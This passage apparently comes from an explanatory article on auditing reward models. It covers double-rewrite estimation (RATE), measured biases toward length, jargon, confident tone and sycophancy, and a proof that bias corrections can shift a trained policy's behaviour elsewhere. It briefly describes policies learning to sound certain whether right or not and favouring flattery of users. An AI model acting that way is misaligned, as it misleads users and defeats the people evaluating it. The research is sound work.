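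The most convincing result came from a follow-up. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some models gave a higher reward when a rewrite added "the hell" to a question like "What do you mean?" They collected 110 such cases and tested five reward models. Three small models preferred the rude version in 51 to 75 per cent of cases, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 30 and 15 per cent. The two versions differ mainly in those two words, so little else could explain a higher reward for the rude one.

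### Why RATE rewrites twice

A language model told to change only one thing in a response can still change others. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos without being asked. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each response twice.

Suppose a polite response has a reward of 5.0. A language model rewrites it without the politeness, and the reward falls to 3.0. The language model then makes that version polite again, and the reward rises to 4.2.

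| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | 5.0 − 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second rewrite and first rewrite | 4.2 − 3.0 | 1.2 |

The naive estimate of 2.0 is too high. The second rewrite restores the politeness but still scores 0.8 points below the original, so the rewriting must have removed something else that the reward model scores highly, perhaps a livelier style. The corrected estimate compares two texts from the rewriter, which both lack whatever was removed.

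For a response that starts without the property, the first rewrite adds it, the second removes it, and the effect is the first rewrite's reward minus the second's. Reber and colleagues average the effect over each kind of response separately and over both together, because adding a property may matter more than removing it. In the earlier example of replies to complaints, for instance, an apology raised the reward for some replies and lowered it for others.

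The method provably gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes the property, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the property. The first assumption can easily fail. If making a response polite adds 20 words, making it blunt removes 20, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word, then a measured effect of 1.2 points includes 0.2 points from length. A second rewrite can't correct this, nor can it separate the effects of length and formatting if the rewriter always changes them together.

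To validate the method, Reber and colleagues needed a property with a known effect. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score, and added typos to the reviews that did. One review with typos scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a false effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

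In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should not depend on length, and selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but drifted as the correlation grew.

The typo test is a fairly easy one for the method, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in, as the first assumption requires. Still, the method's correction is inexpensive, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

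Reber and colleagues compared RATE on real reward models with the simplest approach, which subtracts the average reward of short responses from that of long ones. The simple approach gave much larger estimates of length's effect. Some of what people call length bias may therefore come from the test data, where longer responses are also better in other ways.

### What rewriting has found

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test five properties, with 100 questions for each. They averaged the results over four reward models trained on the same preference dataset. They also had three people judge each pair and took the majority view.

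| Response with more... | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The human column matters because a strong effect on reward isn't necessarily a flaw. The models nearly always preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 per cent of those pairs. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team used that instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.)

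Jargon is the opposite case. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, even though they chose jargon slightly less than half the time, a rate that looks harmless by itself. Two judges choosing independently at the same rates as the models and people would disagree on about 48 per cent of pairs, so the models' choices were no guide to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data, but this is less clear for jargon. In training pairs where only one response used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time, more often than the models did in the test. The gap may have more to do with people disliking jargon when it is the main difference between two answers.

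*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. The correct answers averaged 171 words in their concise form and 477 in their verbose form, and each was paired with an incorrect answer of about 184 words. A model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both forms. The oldest model picked it more often when it was verbose, while several newer ones picked it less often, so they sometimes preferred a wrong answer because it was shorter.

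This seems to contradict the 60.1 per cent in the table, but the models and questions were different. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour length and may have overcorrected.

Starting a correct answer with a hedge like "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one by 22.6 per cent on average. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

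To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt instead of rewriting the response. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
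| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be 0 and the second 100. The AllenAI model looks excellent when tested only on correct suggestions, which is a good reason to test a property both in cases where it helps and in cases where it hurts.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing one direction from the models' internal activations. Doing the same for sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other unwanted effects.

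### Scoring every one-word answer

All these tests require the auditor to name a property first. Nobody would have tested for "the hell" without first seeing it in a rewrite. When the answer is a single token, an auditor can instead score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma. The search needs no attribution, baseline or rewriting, and the rewards are directly comparable because every answer has the same prompt.

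Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the other put "freedom" first. At the bottom, the first had mostly words for violence and slurs, while the second had mostly fragments of computer code. But the second model's next-to-lowest token was "homosexuals", and the first had "blacks" among its lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in harmlessness training data. An auditor checking only a list of properties like length and politeness would have missed these low rankings.

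They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they accounted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best.

The exhaustive search doesn't extend to ordinary responses. Even the smaller vocabulary gives over 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search that doesn't cover every possibility. A low score for a one-word answer also doesn't show that the model penalises the word in a normal sentence. Checking that would require another rewriting test.

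### Fixing one bias can shift another

Once an auditor has found a bias, the developer will probably try to remove it, and someone has to check whether that worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted property. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy because the models had not overvalued these properties before retraining, though changes this small could be due to chance.

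They could see this because they tested the retrained models on the same kind of pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such a test misses some failures. A developer checks the corrected reward model on a fixed audit dataset, but the policy in training writes its own responses, where the property the developer targeted may correlate differently with other properties.

A simplified version of the paper's proof uses three properties of a response: length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy has real value. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of accuracy and 1 per unit of length, and the developer removes the reward for length. If the properties follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty β for moving away from the starting policy is also 1, then

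change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)

change in accuracy = −(correlation of length and accuracy)

Both correlations are those in the starting policy's responses. The table shows four starting policies.

| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | success with a side effect |
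| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit dataset are the same in all four rows, so any score the developer computes from them must be the same too, even if the developer knows the true value of every response in the dataset. Adding more properties or examples to the dataset doesn't help, because the rows differ in the policy.

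The proof doesn't require the policy to pursue a different reward, despite the term "substitution." The reward model in the example doesn't reward confidence. Longer responses were less confident, so the old reward for length had lowered confidence, and removing that reward lets confidence return to its starting level.

In the same paper, the team also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for each token. Without the penalty, training didn't change the language model's confidence or accuracy. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have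 missed the drop in accuracy.

The penalty clearly caused the harm, since each setting had four training runs and the runs without the penalty were fine. It is less clear whether the penalty removed a bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already penalised long correct answers in mathematics, so the penalty may have created a new bias against length. Shorter answers may also have lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to confidence.

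### A length correction that fails within prompts

The paper also retested a published correction for length, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The correction estimates how reward rises with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. This can go wrong when some prompts need longer answers than others, as in this invented example:

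| Prompt | Words in response | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Quick question | 200 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Essay request | 400 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Essay request | 500 | 3 | 0 |

Across all four responses, the original reward rises by 0.006 points per word. Subtracting this trend makes the overall correlation with length exactly zero. But length made no difference to the original reward *within* either prompt, so the corrected model scores the shorter response higher in both. The original correlation came from a difference between the prompts, not from a length bias.

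The results were similar on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The average size of the overall correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four leading models now favoured shorter ones. The correlation had changed sign in three of the four, so their length bias had reversed. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction.

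Fein and colleagues' correction did better in the same kind of test, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes testing a corrected reward model by comparing a policy that optimises it with one that optimises the original. The developer compares the two policies' responses on true quality and on properties that the correction didn't target. The paper proves that this separates the four outcomes, though the proof is short because the outcomes are defined by those differences. The test is practical because best-of-N selection can produce the responses without a full training run. The paper recommends using at least two different starting policies and measuring at least length, confidence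 and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed came with all the necessary evidence.

The test still requires someone to judge true quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to do. It also detects shifts only in the properties someone measures, so finding no shift rules out substitution only among those properties.

### Using attribution to choose what to rewrite

Attribution also misses the policy's behaviour. The four rows of the example have the same reward model, so SHAP or integrated gradients would give the same attributions for the same audit responses in all four. An auditor who uses attribution should also include responses that the policy wrote.

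Attribution depends less on naming a property in advance. Word scores can help an auditor notice a property nobody had thought to test, as long as particular words express it and it occurs in the sample. If "certainly" and "definitely" often score high and "perhaps" scores low, the auditor might suspect that the model rewards confidence. They could then rewrite a few hundred responses to sound less certain, rewrite those versions to sound certain again, and compare the rewards.

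Attribution could also improve the rewriting. In Jiang and colleagues' method, GPT-4o guesses which words relate to each property without information about how the reward model treats them. They say they would like the rewriting to depend more closely on the model it is meant to explain. An auditor could give GPT-4o the words with the highest attributions and ask it to base its rewrites on those instead. None of these studies tried this, but it would be easy to test by counting how many more preferences these rewrites reverse than rewrites based on randomly chosen words.
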